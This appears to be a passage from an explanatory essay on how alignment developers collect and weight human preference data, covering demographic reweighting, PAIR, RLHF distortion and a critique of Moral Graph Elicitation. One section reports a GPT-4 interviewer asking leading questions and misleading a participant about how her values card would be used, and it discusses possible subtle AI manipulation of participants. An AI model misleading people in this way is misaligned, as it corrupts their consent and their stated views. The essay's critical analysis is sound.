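In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested a larger model, Llama 3 8B, on five datasets, including DICES and two of the POPQUORN tasks. The datasets contained 147,297 judgments by 2,614 people. The model received either the text alone or the text with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a number identifying the rater, or both.

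For new texts judged by raters the model had already encountered, the demographic details improved predictions, and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the details to the number brought no substantial further improvement. For raters the model had never encountered, either kind of information made at most a negligible difference.

The researchers then found that, in the test with familiar raters, the demographic details had mostly benefited people with a combination of traits that nobody else shared. A description such as "Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 who finished high school" fitted only one person in the data, so the model could use it to identify him. For people with common combinations, the gains were neither large nor consistent.

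### How both findings can hold

A real difference between groups can be a poor guide to individuals, as the two-group example used earlier to calculate recruitment bias shows. Response X is preferred by 70% of one half of the population and 40% of the other, which makes 55% overall and puts each group 15 points from the average. The variance in people's choices is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Group membership accounts for 0.15² = 0.0225 of this, or 9%, and the other 91% is variation among people in the same group.

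Guessing that everybody prefers X would be right 55% of the time. Guessing X for the first group and the alternative for the second would be right 65% of the time. This 10-point improvement requires a 30-point gap between the groups, and most of the differences in POPQUORN are much smaller. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a difference of 0.29 points between two groups of equal size explains only about 2% of the variance in ratings.

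Yet the same 30-point gap produced a nine-point error in the unbalanced pool, because averaging over many people removes individual variation but not the group difference. A pollster who wants the average therefore needs the right mix of groups, while a developer who wants to know what one user likes learns much more from that user's earlier choices, which already reflect any influence of the user's background. Orlikowski and colleagues make a related point about the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

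Homan and colleagues fitted a model to the DICES ratings that allowed for each rater's general strictness. When they also let the effect of race vary with gender, age and education, the model's score for predicting ratings it had not been fitted to improved by about 0.05%, from −47,374 to −47,349. The combined effects of race and gender may be real, but they hardly help to predict the next rating by someone whose other ratings are known.

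The studies that found little also have limits. They averaged over broad collections of text, so a few items that divide groups sharply, like the lynching conversation, would barely change the average. In the DICES test with unfamiliar raters, the model learned from only 86 people, too few to reveal much about any combination of four traits. But a small sample doesn't explain the result for the largest dataset, where the model learned from 1,036 people and demographics still didn't help. All of these studies concern ratings of single texts or conversations, so group differences could be larger or smaller when raters compare chatbot replies.

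### Reweighting the answers

When groups do differ, the simplest correction is post-stratification, which pollsters use routinely. Each rater gets a weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample

In the example, the first group is 80% of the rater pool and the second is 20%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% |
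| Share of the pool | 80% | 20% |
| Weight | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Prefer X | 70% | 40% |

Among 500 raters, the 400 in the first group now count as 250, and the 100 in the second group also count as 250. The weighted share that prefers X is (250 × 70% + 250 × 40%) / 500 = 55%, which is correct. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward difference falls from 0.58 to 0.20. To apply the weights in training, the developer multiplies each comparison's contribution to the reward model's loss by the rater's weight.

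The shares must be calculated in the same unit the developer is counting, such as raters or comparisons. Suppose, as before, that each rater in the first group completes 300 comparisons and each in the second completes 100. The first group then supplies 92% of the comparisons, and the correct weights per comparison are 0.54 and 6.5. A developer who used 0.625 and 2.5, the weights based on shares of raters, would still get 62.5% for X.

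Weighting makes estimates less precise, because a few people's answers count for a lot. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted answers that would carry the same information is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 1,000 raters in the same proportions, the weights add up to 800 × 0.625 + 200 × 2.5 = 1,000. Their squares add up to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640. Weighting raises the standard error of the 55% estimate from 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points, a small increase compared with the nine-point bias it removes. The loss of precision grows quickly as the pool becomes more lopsided. If only 5% of the 1,000 raters came from the second group, the effective sample size would be 190.

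If the groups gave the same answers, weighting would have this drawback and no benefit. It therefore makes sense to weight only on traits that affect both who takes part and what they choose. The developer also needs to know each group's share of the target population. A census provides these shares for age and sex, but for the users of a particular chatbot, often only the company that runs it could work them out.

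Grouping raters by many traits at once leaves too few people in each group. Orlikowski and colleagues report that among the 262 people who rated Reddit comments for POPQUORN, the most common combination of gender, age, race and education had 17 members, and many combinations had only one. A single careless rater could then represent a whole group, and a combination with no raters cannot be weighted. Survey statisticians often use raking instead, which matches the totals for each trait separately. Raking corrects the numbers of women and of South Asian people, but not necessarily the number of South Asian women, a group for which Homan and colleagues found some of their clearest differences.

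### When volunteers differ from the rest of their group

Post-stratification assumes that the raters in each group choose the way its other members would. In the example, the 100 raters in the second group represent the 4,900 members who didn't become raters. The ratings alone can't show whether the assumption holds.

The earlier quota sample failed because the volunteers from the second group were chatbot enthusiasts. Weighting would fail for the same reason, and it can even increase the error. Suppose that 80% of the volunteers from the second group prefer X, although only 40% of the whole group does. The unweighted estimate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 80% = 72%. The weighted estimate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 80% = 75%, which is further from the true 55% because weighting gives more influence to the least typical people.

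Weighting on more demographics would not help, because the trait that matters here is enthusiasm for chatbots. If a good survey had measured how often the public uses chatbots, the developer could ask raters the same question and weight on that too. Otherwise, it could select a random sample of, say, 100 people from the second group, pay them well enough that most agree, and have them answer a few of the same comparisons. A result near 40% would reveal the problem, since the standard error for 100 people is about five points.

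### Copying answers instead of weighting them

Some training software makes it awkward to give each example its own weight. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, get round this by changing the dataset instead. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), works as follows:

1. Sort the annotators into groups and calculate the post-stratification weights.
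2. Multiply all the weights by the same constant, so that they are close to whole numbers. Only their relative sizes matter.
3. Round each weight, and copy each annotation until it appears that many times.
4. Train the model on the enlarged dataset in the usual way.

In the two-group example, multiplying 0.625 and 2.5 by 1.6 gives 1 and 4, so each comparison from the second group appears four times. The 500 raters made one comparison each, and their answers become 800 rows, of which 280 + 160 = 440, or 55%, favour X. If the developer skipped step 2 and rounded the weights to 1 and 3, the result would be 57%. The copies contain no new information, so anyone who treats the 800 rows as 800 people's opinions will overstate the precision of the result.

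Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on Kern and colleagues' 3,000 tweets. They took the share of people who had called each tweet offensive and invented two equally common types of annotator. Type A was less likely than average to call any tweet offensive, by between 5 and 30 percentage points depending on the run, and type B was more likely by the same amount. The researchers then generated four sets of labels:

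- a representative set, with six labels per tweet from type A and six from type B;
- an unbalanced set, with six from type A and three from type B;
- a more unbalanced set, with nine from type A and three from type B;
- a PAIR set, made from the six-to-three set by using each type B label twice.

They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on each set and tested it on 500 other tweets. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of the original annotators who had called it offensive. Models trained on the PAIR set did about as well as those trained on the representative set. Those trained on the unbalanced sets did worse, and their errors grew as the two types differed more. This is expected, because with a 30-point bias in each direction, the average of six type A labels and three type B labels is 10 points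 too low, and the average of nine and three is 15 points too low.

F1 scores hardly differed between the four sets. If the predicted probability falls from 80% to 70%, the model still calls the tweet offensive. A developer who checked only how often a reward model picks the reply people preferred could miss the same problem. RLHF uses the size of the reward difference as well as its direction. With the KL weight τ at 1, a difference of 0.58 multiplies the language model's odds of writing X by 1.8, while the correct 0.20 would multiply them by 1.2.

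PAIR did not improve the models that detected hate speech. Eckman and colleagues suspect that the label was too rare, at about 17% of annotations. They also suspect that their simulation distorted it, because a probability near zero cannot fall by 30 points. When they repeated the exercise with only the tweets on which the original annotators had disagreed, PAIR appeared to help with both labels.

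The simulation shows that a correction to the labels carries through to the trained model. It can't show that real demographic weights would work, because the researchers generated every type B label from the same probabilities, which made the type B annotators in the small sample typical of their type. The researchers acknowledge that real groups are less uniform, and that it is hard to know which characteristics matter for a given task.

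Weighting preference data raises further difficulties. The tweets had at least nine labels each, but nearly every prompt in PRISM has comparisons only from the person who wrote it. Including four copies of that person's comparison quadruples the influence of their quirks and of the topic they chose. If older people ask more about travel, giving older raters more weight also gives travel more weight. The developer could avoid this by giving all raters the same prompts. The sortition experiment described earlier is more encouraging, since weighting participants improved models trained on real comparisons from PRISM.

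### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose the weights work perfectly and the reward model scores X 0.20 higher than Y. A reward model fitted to the first group alone would score X 0.85 higher, and one fitted to the second group alone would score Y 0.41 higher. The pooled difference matches neither group's preferences, and it makes the language model slightly more likely to write X for everybody, including the people who mostly prefer Y.

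Pooling votes can also hide how strongly people prefer one reply to another, and it hides more when people choose more reliably. Suppose 55% of users get one more unit of benefit from reply X than from reply Y, and 45% get ten more units from Y. Y is much better on average. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a person picks X is σ(β × (benefit of X − benefit of Y)), where β describes how reliably people pick the reply they value more. If β is 1, those who slightly favour X pick it 73% of the time, and the others almost never do. X gets 0.55 × 73% = 40% of the votes, so Y wins. If β is 5, even people with a slight preference almost always act on it, so X wins with 55% of the votes despite being worse on average.

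Theorists measure the loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that the trained model delivers. In 2025, Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β when users want different things. In response, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies that the reference model (π_ref in the penalised objective) tends to write. For a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, they prove that distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is an upper limit on the mismatch. With no mismatch, distortion grows at most in proportion to β, and they show that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

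These results are reassuring about RLHF, but they conflict with the advice to show raters more varied replies. A religious reply that the model would almost never write gives religious raters something to choose, but it also increases the mismatch. The results are also worst-case bounds on an average, so a model could do well by that standard and still serve a minority badly.

### Separate models, distributions and personalisation

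A developer could train a separate reward model for each group. In the two-group example, giving everyone X satisfies 55% of people, while giving each group the reply that most of its members prefer satisfies 65%. But each model has less data to learn from. With 100 raters from the second group, the estimate that 40% of its members prefer X has a standard error of about five points. The developer must also find out which group a user belongs to, which might mean asking about race or guessing it. The model would then treat the user as a typical member of that group.

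Orlikowski and colleagues found that knowing a new rater's age, gender, race and education barely improved predictions, so separate models for groups defined by these traits would probably be little better than a shared one. Group comparisons are more useful for checking a shared model. A developer can measure how well it predicts each group's choices and look more closely at the groups where it does badly.

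Another option is to predict the spread of opinion instead of a single score. Two replies might both average 60 out of 100, one because everybody finds it acceptable and the other because half love it and half dislike it. The 2025 experiments provide some evidence that models can learn such differences. On the texts that divided raters most, models given information about who each rater was predicted the spread of ratings more accurately than models given only the text. In four of the five tasks, they did almost as well on divisive texts as on others. The developer still has to decide how to use the spread, and might, for instance, prefer a reply that nobody hates to one with a slightly higher average.

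Personalisation learns from each user's own choices instead of using groups. Identifying a rater helped far more than describing one, which supports this approach. But that help disappeared for unfamiliar raters, so a new user has to supply some choices first. In PRISM-X, personalisation improved only slightly on the pooled model, though it may do better with more data per person or on subjects where tastes differ more.

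### When to keep disagreement

Before weighting groups or separating them, a developer should check for measurement invariance, since weighting would otherwise only blend answers to two different questions.

How a developer should treat disagreement depends on what the raters' answers are meant to represent. In DICES, a safety expert's label differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of the 350 conversations, usually because the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". If the raters' job was to apply the company's policy, the majority's verdicts in these cases are mistakes, and the developer should correct them or clarify the guidelines. If the raters were supplying evidence about what the public finds safe, overruling them would defeat the purpose of asking. When raters disagree about facts, the developer needs better evidence and has no reason to preserve the wrong answer.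 Disagreement about tone or length is worth keeping, because different users can be given different replies.

Ratings of harm are harder to adjust, because a company may need one rule for everyone and the majority may not be the people at risk. In the lynching conversation, 61 of the 104 raters said "unsafe", partly because the pool had almost as many Black raters as White ones. Suppose the developer used only these two groups and weighted White and Black raters five to one, roughly their ratio in the US population. The share calling the reply unsafe would be (5 × 36% + 70%) / 6 = 42%, and the majority verdict would change to "safe". This share is a fair estimate of the two groups' combined opinion, but a bad basis for deciding whether the reply is acceptable, because it gives less weight to the people most likely to recognise the harm.

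For safety questions, the developer could keep each group's result separate and review any reply that a large share of any one group calls unsafe. This method needs more raters than DICES had. With 25 people in a group, a result near 50% has a standard error of ten percentage points, so a developer who checks five groups on hundreds of replies will flag many replies by chance. The developer should show the flagged replies to new raters from the same group before changing the model's behaviour.

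## Interviewing people to build values cards and a moral graph

Suppose a Christian girl tells a chatbot that she is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. If a developer shows raters one reply urging her to keep the baby and another explaining how to arrange an abortion, the raters will probably split according to their views on abortion. Better sampling, wording and weighting would measure that split more accurately, but the developer still wouldn't know how the chatbot should answer.

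Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose asking people what a chatbot should pay attention to when it answers. In their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot interviews each participant and summarises the answer on a values card. Other participants then judge which cards are wiser than others, and their judgments form a network called a moral graph. The researchers tried this on 500 Americans using three scenarios, one of which was the abortion question. OpenAI funded the work, and Lowe was a researcher there for most of it.

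### Values as things people pay attention to

A preference for one reply doesn't show why the person chose it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that the choice could come from a deeply held value, but also from social pressure, a passing fad or an addiction. They also argue that nobody can collect preferences without some prior idea of what people value, because there are infinitely many comparisons to choose from. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether someone values integrity must already understand integrity to think of asking about keeping a promise under pressure.

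Asking people to state their values in writing can also produce vague answers. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public chose principles that included "The AI should be fun". Klingefjord and colleagues note that two people who approve of this statement may not mean the same thing by it. On abortion, people tend to offer slogans, which show which side they are on but give a chatbot little help with its reply.

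Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Their example is choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a dear friend. Being open is only a practical requirement. You may also look for a restaurant where the two of you can talk intimately, which reflects something you care about beyond the meal.

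They then define a value more specifically as a set of "constitutive attentional policies" that people often use together in the same kind of choice. An attentional policy is something a person pays attention to when making a choice, and it is constitutive if the person considers paying attention to it part of living well. By this definition, honesty is several values. One person who tries to be honest attends to how strong the evidence is, another to how the listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true as they say them.

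Applied to the abortion scenario, the definition gives results like these, based on criteria that participants supplied:

| Starting position | The value in a word or two | What the person would have the chatbot attend to |
|---|---|---|
| "Pro-choice" | Freedom, agency | Ways to help the girl decide for herself, free of anyone else's agenda |
| Follow the religious leader | Authority, tradition | People in her life with more experience, who could help her gain perspective |

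A single reply could do both, which is why the researchers expect people to agree more about values than about preferences. But neither criterion addresses whether abortion is wrong, and for some participants that is the whole question. The researchers could answer that a chatbot talking to a frightened girl doesn't have to settle the ethics of abortion, and that people who disagree about the ethics may still agree on how to treat her. That is plausible, but people would then be agreeing on a narrower question than the one that divided them.

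### The interview

The other two scenarios were a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Participants began by choosing one of the three scenarios. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked them what ChatGPT should consider in its response.

Few people describe their values as things they attend to, so the chatbot had several ways to draw these out. It could ask what the participant pays attention to in similar choices, or what good thing a rule is meant to protect. It could also ask for a story about a time when the participant lived by the value or, if none came to mind, about someone the participant admired. When it had enough material, it checked that the things the participant attended to were more than practical means to an end. It then wrote a card with a title, a short summary and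 a list of them, which the participant could ask to change.

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one abortion interview in full. They chose the participant whose opening answer an automated grader had rated the most ideological. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that an abortion would be murder. Asked for a personal story, she said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was mostly concerned about herself. She said she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. She now thinks about how others would feel, she said, and believes the Bible gives guidance for almost any situation.

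GPT-4 wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The chatbot asked the participant whether the card was accurate. She said it was, as long as the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". It asked again whether the card was accurate, and she said no. When it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value and left the card unchanged.

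This is a poor interview by survey standards. The card omits the condition she stated three times and her concern for how others would feel. It lists "feelings of loyalty and blessing", which she never mentioned. GPT-4 may have invented them, or the card may have come from another participant, since the system showed people an existing card whenever it judged that one expressed the same value. The chatbot also asked leading questions, such as whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions, and she agreed. The most serious problem is that she gave her final answer after the chatbot had told her something misleading. The card went into a graph that the researchers intended to guide a model's behaviour with everyone.

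One interview can't show how often this happened, but the researchers present it as a success in which the process found the value behind a slogan. The slogan could equally have been the value. The interviewee believed that God forbids abortion, and the format accepts only things to attend to, so it can't record a prohibition.

Edelman and Klingefjord had foreseen some of this when they described their plans before the trial, in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023). They warned that the chatbot might "lead the witness", and that people might accept cards that didn't represent their position, or even false values that served whoever ran the system. They also worried that the interview would work better for people who are educated, introspective or fluent in English.

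### Merging the cards

If every participant had a unique card, nobody could tell which values people shared. The system therefore searched the pool of existing cards for ones with criteria similar to each new card's, and a language model judged whether any of them expressed the same value. Two cards counted as the same only if someone following either list of criteria would attend to exactly the same things. If the system found a match, it showed the participant the existing card and asked how well it represented what they cared about. Otherwise, it added the new card to the pool.

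Merging left 85 cards from about 500 people. Afterwards, 95% of participants told the researchers that the merged card represented them well.

### A story about becoming wiser

The cards alone would not determine what a chatbot should do when two of them conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues reject voting for the most popular card or averaging people's values, for two reasons. People's values depend on their circumstances, so an average would lose information about which values suit which situations. People also learn, and an average would give the values of someone who has just begun to think about a problem as much weight as those of someone who has lived through it.

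Instead, they ask participants to judge changes from one value to another. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if they would no longer need the second after learning to choose by the first. The new value might clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters. Changing one's mind about what is important doesn't count. In the parenting scenario, participants saw sparking a child's curiosity as wiser than instilling discipline, but they saw neither curiosity nor a healthy family life as wiser than the other, because both matter in their own way.

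The procedure for each comparison was as follows:

1. GPT-4 grouped cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other.
2. For a pair of cards, it wrote down what both were really about, what the change had clarified about the old value, and how each item on the old list applied to the new one.
3. It turned this into a short story about a fictional person who used to live by one card and now lives by the other, in a context such as "when advising someone in distress".
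4. Participants read the story with both cards and said whether the person had become wiser. Each participant judged three stories, which the system picked for their similarity to the participant's own card.
5. If enough participants agreed, the system added a link from the old card to the new one, for that context only.

According to the 2024 paper, a link needed a majority. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the researchers' first report on the trial in October 2023, describes stricter rules. The system discarded a link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were widely scattered. One link that participants agreed on, in the abortion scenario, was that it is wiser to help someone who is confused about a choice to engage with the confusion than to help them follow their intuition.

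The card from the published interview ended up in a part of the graph about religion. The highest-ranked card there was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that card, ChatGPT would consider the girl's personal relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience, although the participant's original answer had left nothing to her conscience.

### How PageRank passes votes along

The researchers chose the best card for each context using PageRank, Google's original ranking method, which works much like the ranking of PRISM's models described earlier. The hypothetical person now moves between cards, following a link from the current card 85% of the time (the usual damping factor) and otherwise jumping to a random card. If the current card has no outgoing links, the person always jumps at random. A card's score is again the long-run share of time the person spends on it.

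Suppose that three religious cards have two links between them, invented for illustration. Participants judged A, "ask a trusted mentor", wiser than B, "adhere to your religion". They also judged D, "examine your conscience", wiser than A. D has no outgoing link, so its score is spread evenly over all three cards. The random jumps add 0.15/3 = 0.05 to each card, which gives

B = 0.05 + 0.85 × D/3

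A = 0.05 + 0.85 × (B + D/3)

D = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A + D/3)

The PageRank scores are about 0.18 for B, 0.34 for A and 0.47 for D. A and D have one direct vote each, so a simple count would leave them tied. PageRank puts D ahead because D's vote comes from a card that participants had judged wiser than another.

The 2023 design post defends this with an example in which Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about this subject, so it may be reasonable to count Alice's vote towards Carla's value as well. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know, then asking those people for their own recommendations.

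But Alice has never seen Carla's card and might dislike it. For example, someone who thinks the girl should talk to a mentor may have a priest in mind and not want her to rely on her own conscience. The researchers acknowledge that they assume judgments of wisdom carry over from one link to the next. They say this seems to hold for one step but needs more research.

The effect can be large. If six cards linked to A instead of one, and D still had only its link from A, D would narrowly keep first place, and A would need a seventh card to overtake it. The people who judged the single story about A and D would therefore outweigh everyone who voted for A in the other six comparisons. The designers recognised that passing votes along could make the process less democratically legitimate, and suggested a setting to control how far votes are passed.

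Klingefjord and colleagues say this feature allows expertise to rise without anyone choosing the experts beforehand. They used a language model to find 60 interviews in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common card among these participants was "Informed Autonomy", which 22% of them produced. As votes accumulated, this card rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

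This is one card in one scenario, and the paper doesn't follow the progress of the 19 other cards that the rest of the 60 interviews produced. The woman in the published interview had also once expected to have an abortion, so she probably counts as an expert by this test, yet participants preferred another card to hers. Experts disagreed with each other, and the ranking favoured one of their views. That would be a good result if the favoured view is wiser, but the only evidence for that is the votes themselves.

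### From the graph to a reply

The trial built the graph but did not train a model on it, though the paper suggests how to do so. The developer would identify the context of a conversation, look up the highest-ranked card for that context, and have people or a language model score possible replies by how well each reply follows the card. The scores would be the training signal, as in ordinary RLHF. If the girl asked for advice and then began to panic, the context would change and another card would apply.

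A card's list of criteria makes this scoring easier than a principle such as "be helpful" would. A reply can also be traced back to a card, and the card to the people who proposed it and voted for it. This is an advantage over a reward model, whose scores come with no explanation of why one reply ranks above another. Errors are also easier to trace, as the published interview shows.

### What the trial found

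The participants came from Prolific and represented the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes. The interview produced a card for 97% of them, and the final graph had 85 cards and 100 links.

In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented. About 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for other participants. Republicans were even more likely than Democrats to endorse the values they had submitted and voted for.

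For comparison, the researchers ran two exercises on Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Each had 300 participants from a sample equivalent to the main one. The first repeated the Collective Constitutional AI study's question, which invited people to help pick rules for a chatbot. The second used the abortion scenario and started the discussion with 25 opening answers from the interviews. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every survey question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy, including whether people trusted the process.

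The comparison shows that people liked the whole process better than Pol.is, but it doesn't show which parts accounted for the preference. Participants in the main trial had a private conversation with an attentive chatbot, received a polished summary of their views and read stories about personal growth. Those on Pol.is voted on a list of other people's comments. In the abortion version, that list began with the raw answers that the interviews were designed to improve on. A group that had the interview without the stories, or a friendly chat that produced no card, would have helped separate these influences.

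Another widely repeated result is that 89% of participants thought the graph was fair, but descriptions of what the 89% measured differ. According to the paper's main text, the researchers showed people their own card between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and asked whether their card had ended up in a fair position. An appendix describes the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card over their own. In the 2025 retelling by Edelman and colleagues, 89% agreed that both the process and its output were fair. These are separate claims, since someone can accept that their card lost fairly without thinking that the winner is wiser. The main text's description is the most detailed and supports only the weakest of the three.

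The first report also says that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on values despite their different views on abortion. To confirm this, the researchers looked for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat voted for different cards but both judged the same third card wiser than their own, and they found some. Among 500 people, though, such cases would probably exist even if the two parties usually disagreed, so the share of pairs that converged would have been more informative.

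### Satisfaction and validity

Most of this evidence is people saying they were satisfied, but people can be happy with a card that isn't a valid measure of their values. A horoscope can also feel accurate, because it is flattering and general enough to fit almost anyone. Edelman and colleagues raise a similar concern about collecting values as free text. They write that in a long dialogue with an AI, it becomes hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what the model suggested and they accepted. Satisfaction may then reflect success or "subtle manipulation, with no clear way to tell the difference". They believe a more structured definition of values gives some protection, but GPT-4 still writes the cards.

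The same problem affects the evidence of robustness, which the paper defines as being hard for an outside party to influence. The researchers had a language model rate how ideological each person's opening answer was, and found no correlation between that rating and whether the person later felt that their values expressed what they cared about. This suggests that the interview didn't alienate people with strong views. But nobody tried to influence the participants, so the result can't show that they would be hard to influence. A more direct test would be to show a random half of participants a campaign advertisement about abortion beforehand and see whether their cards changed.

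The researchers also did not report interviewing the same people twice. OpenAI reports that many of the ten teams it funded under the same programme found that public views changed often. If a second interview a week later produced a different card, the first card might have recorded a preference constructed during the interview. Repeating the interview with a different language model or a human interviewer would also show how much of the card came from GPT-4.

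A developer could also test whether cards predict participants' choices. The developer would write one reply to the girl that follows a participant's card and another that follows a stranger's, then ask the participant to pick one without knowing which is which. If people chose the reply based on their own card no more than half the time, their satisfaction with the card would be weak evidence that it captures their values. In 2023 the Institute said it planned to generate replies from the cards and check that participants felt the replies represented their values.

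### Stories that argue for one side

When participants voted on a link, they read an argument in favour of it. In the published parenting example, a narrator who used to instil discipline now says, "I understand that curiosity can be a more powerful driver". Participants are then asked whether this person has become wiser. To say no, they have to reject the narrator's account of their own growth, without having heard from anyone who changed in the other direction or regretted the change.

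Survey respondents tend to say yes, and these stories probably strengthen that tendency. Suppose 70% of people would agree with any well-told story of personal growth, regardless of the cards involved. A story about moving from discipline to curiosity would get 70% support and create a link. If GPT-4 had instead written about a permissive parent who learns that children need discipline before their curiosity can lead anywhere, that story would also get 70% and create a link. The researchers could have measured this effect by giving a random half of the voters a story that ran the other way. If one direction got 80% and the other 60%, only the 20-point difference would reflect the cards.

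Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people judge a change better when they have heard the reasons for it, and that the stories supply those reasons. They acknowledge that GPT-4 could bias the process, and that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest that stories of real changes from users' own conversations could eventually replace the generated ones. That would help, though someone would still have to choose which stories to show.

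The researchers also cite the graph's consistency. The 2024 paper found only one small cycle, in which following the links leads back to the starting card. The 2023 report says voters were divided over the direction of only two of the 71 links with enough votes to consider. Random voting might be expected to produce a less consistent graph, but GPT-4 selected which changes to write about. If its selections tended to favour the same values every time, participants who agreed with everything would also produce a consistent graph. Cycles are also fairly rare by chance. If three cards are all linked to each other and a coin toss decides the direction of each link, they form a cycle only a quarter of the time.

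GPT-4's selection left out most possible comparisons. The 85 cards form 3,570 possible pairs, and the 100 links cover less than 3% of them. Many of the other pairs would make little sense, such as a card about parenting with a card about riots. But a card that GPT-4 never proposed as an improvement on another could not rise, just as raters can't choose a reply they aren't shown. GPT-4's own leanings may have influenced its selection. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested favoured self-expression over survival values in English, and both "Informed Autonomy" and a card about personal growth sound much like self-expression. However, nobody has checked which kinds of card GPT-4 tended to promote.

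Changing the instructions to the model might also change the stories. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models assign blame in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Small edits to the text had limited effect, but changing the point of view, or whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, systematically changed whom it blamed. Verdicts were least stable for dilemmas with no clear answer. The study didn't involve moral graphs, but GPT-4 wrote the stories for the moral graph using a fixed sequence of prompts about such dilemmas. A developer should try several versions of the sequence and see whether the same cards win.

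Another weakness is the small number of votes. If each of the 500 participants judged three stories, there were 1,500 votes, or at most 15 per link on average. With 15 votes, a result near 50% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Links with overwhelming support would appear again if the trial were repeated, but a link that passed by nine votes to six might not, and PageRank would pass any error in that link on to every card further along the chain.

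### Whether cards transfer to other situations

A chatbot will meet far more situations than researchers can ask about, so cards from one scenario need to work in others. Klingefjord and colleagues tested this by showing participants cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and asking which would be wise to apply. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the times they saw them, and those from the other two 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards generalise.

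According to a footnote, the system took the 12 cards that participants had chosen most often when shown them and the 12 newest, ranked these by similarity to the participant's own card, and displayed the top six. Someone whose card was about letting the girl decide for herself might therefore have seen a parenting card about letting a child find his own motivation. The test shows that people accept cards resembling their own, wherever the cards came from. It shows little about how a typical parenting card would apply to abortion, because the system would seldom have displayed one.

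The result is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' claims that values are highly contextual and that their cards are specific enough to guide behaviour in a particular situation. If cards written about a riot or a child's homework suit the abortion question just as well, they may be rather general. Including some random cards, and a few that clearly didn't belong, would have shown whether participants were distinguishing between the cards.

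The paper's other evidence is a sample conversation about a child who dislikes taking Ritalin, in which GPT-4 drew on cards from the trial. The replies look sensible, but one of the researchers played the parent, and there was no blind comparison with GPT-4's ordinary replies.

### Limits that the researchers accept

Klingefjord and colleagues list several limits besides the model's bias. All the participants were American, and the method might work differently in countries such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. It takes fifteen minutes per person, which is a lot to ask, and about 35,000 tokens (words or word fragments that the language model reads or writes), while Pol.is needs no language model. Participants also describe what they themselves would attend to, but the right values for a chatbot may differ from those for a human friend or therapist.

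The researchers also expect the method to fail when one group can gain only at another's expense. Participants would then vote for their own side's card whatever the story, and the researchers hope that this would show up as cycles in the graph. If it did, they would give the groups separate models or settle the matter by a vote. This safeguard works only if both sides are large enough to win links. If participants were split 80% to 20% and everyone voted for their own side, the larger group would win every comparison and the graph would contain no cycles. The rule against links that a substantial minority opposes might catch this, depending on how large a minority counts as substantial.

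Another limitation, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that participants chose their own scenario. The people who discussed abortion were those who wanted to, and they may have held stronger views or had more experience of it than other Americans. Balancing the sample of 500 by age, sex and politics doesn't make the people in each scenario representative.

The most important caution in the 2023 report is that participants judged only the process, and none of them had used a model trained on the graph. The Institute expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disliked.

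### What has happened since the trial

In 2023 the Institute planned a larger graph with 100 scenarios and participants from around the world. It estimated that recruiting the participants and running the language model would cost $50,000. According to the 2024 paper, the team was already training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred it.

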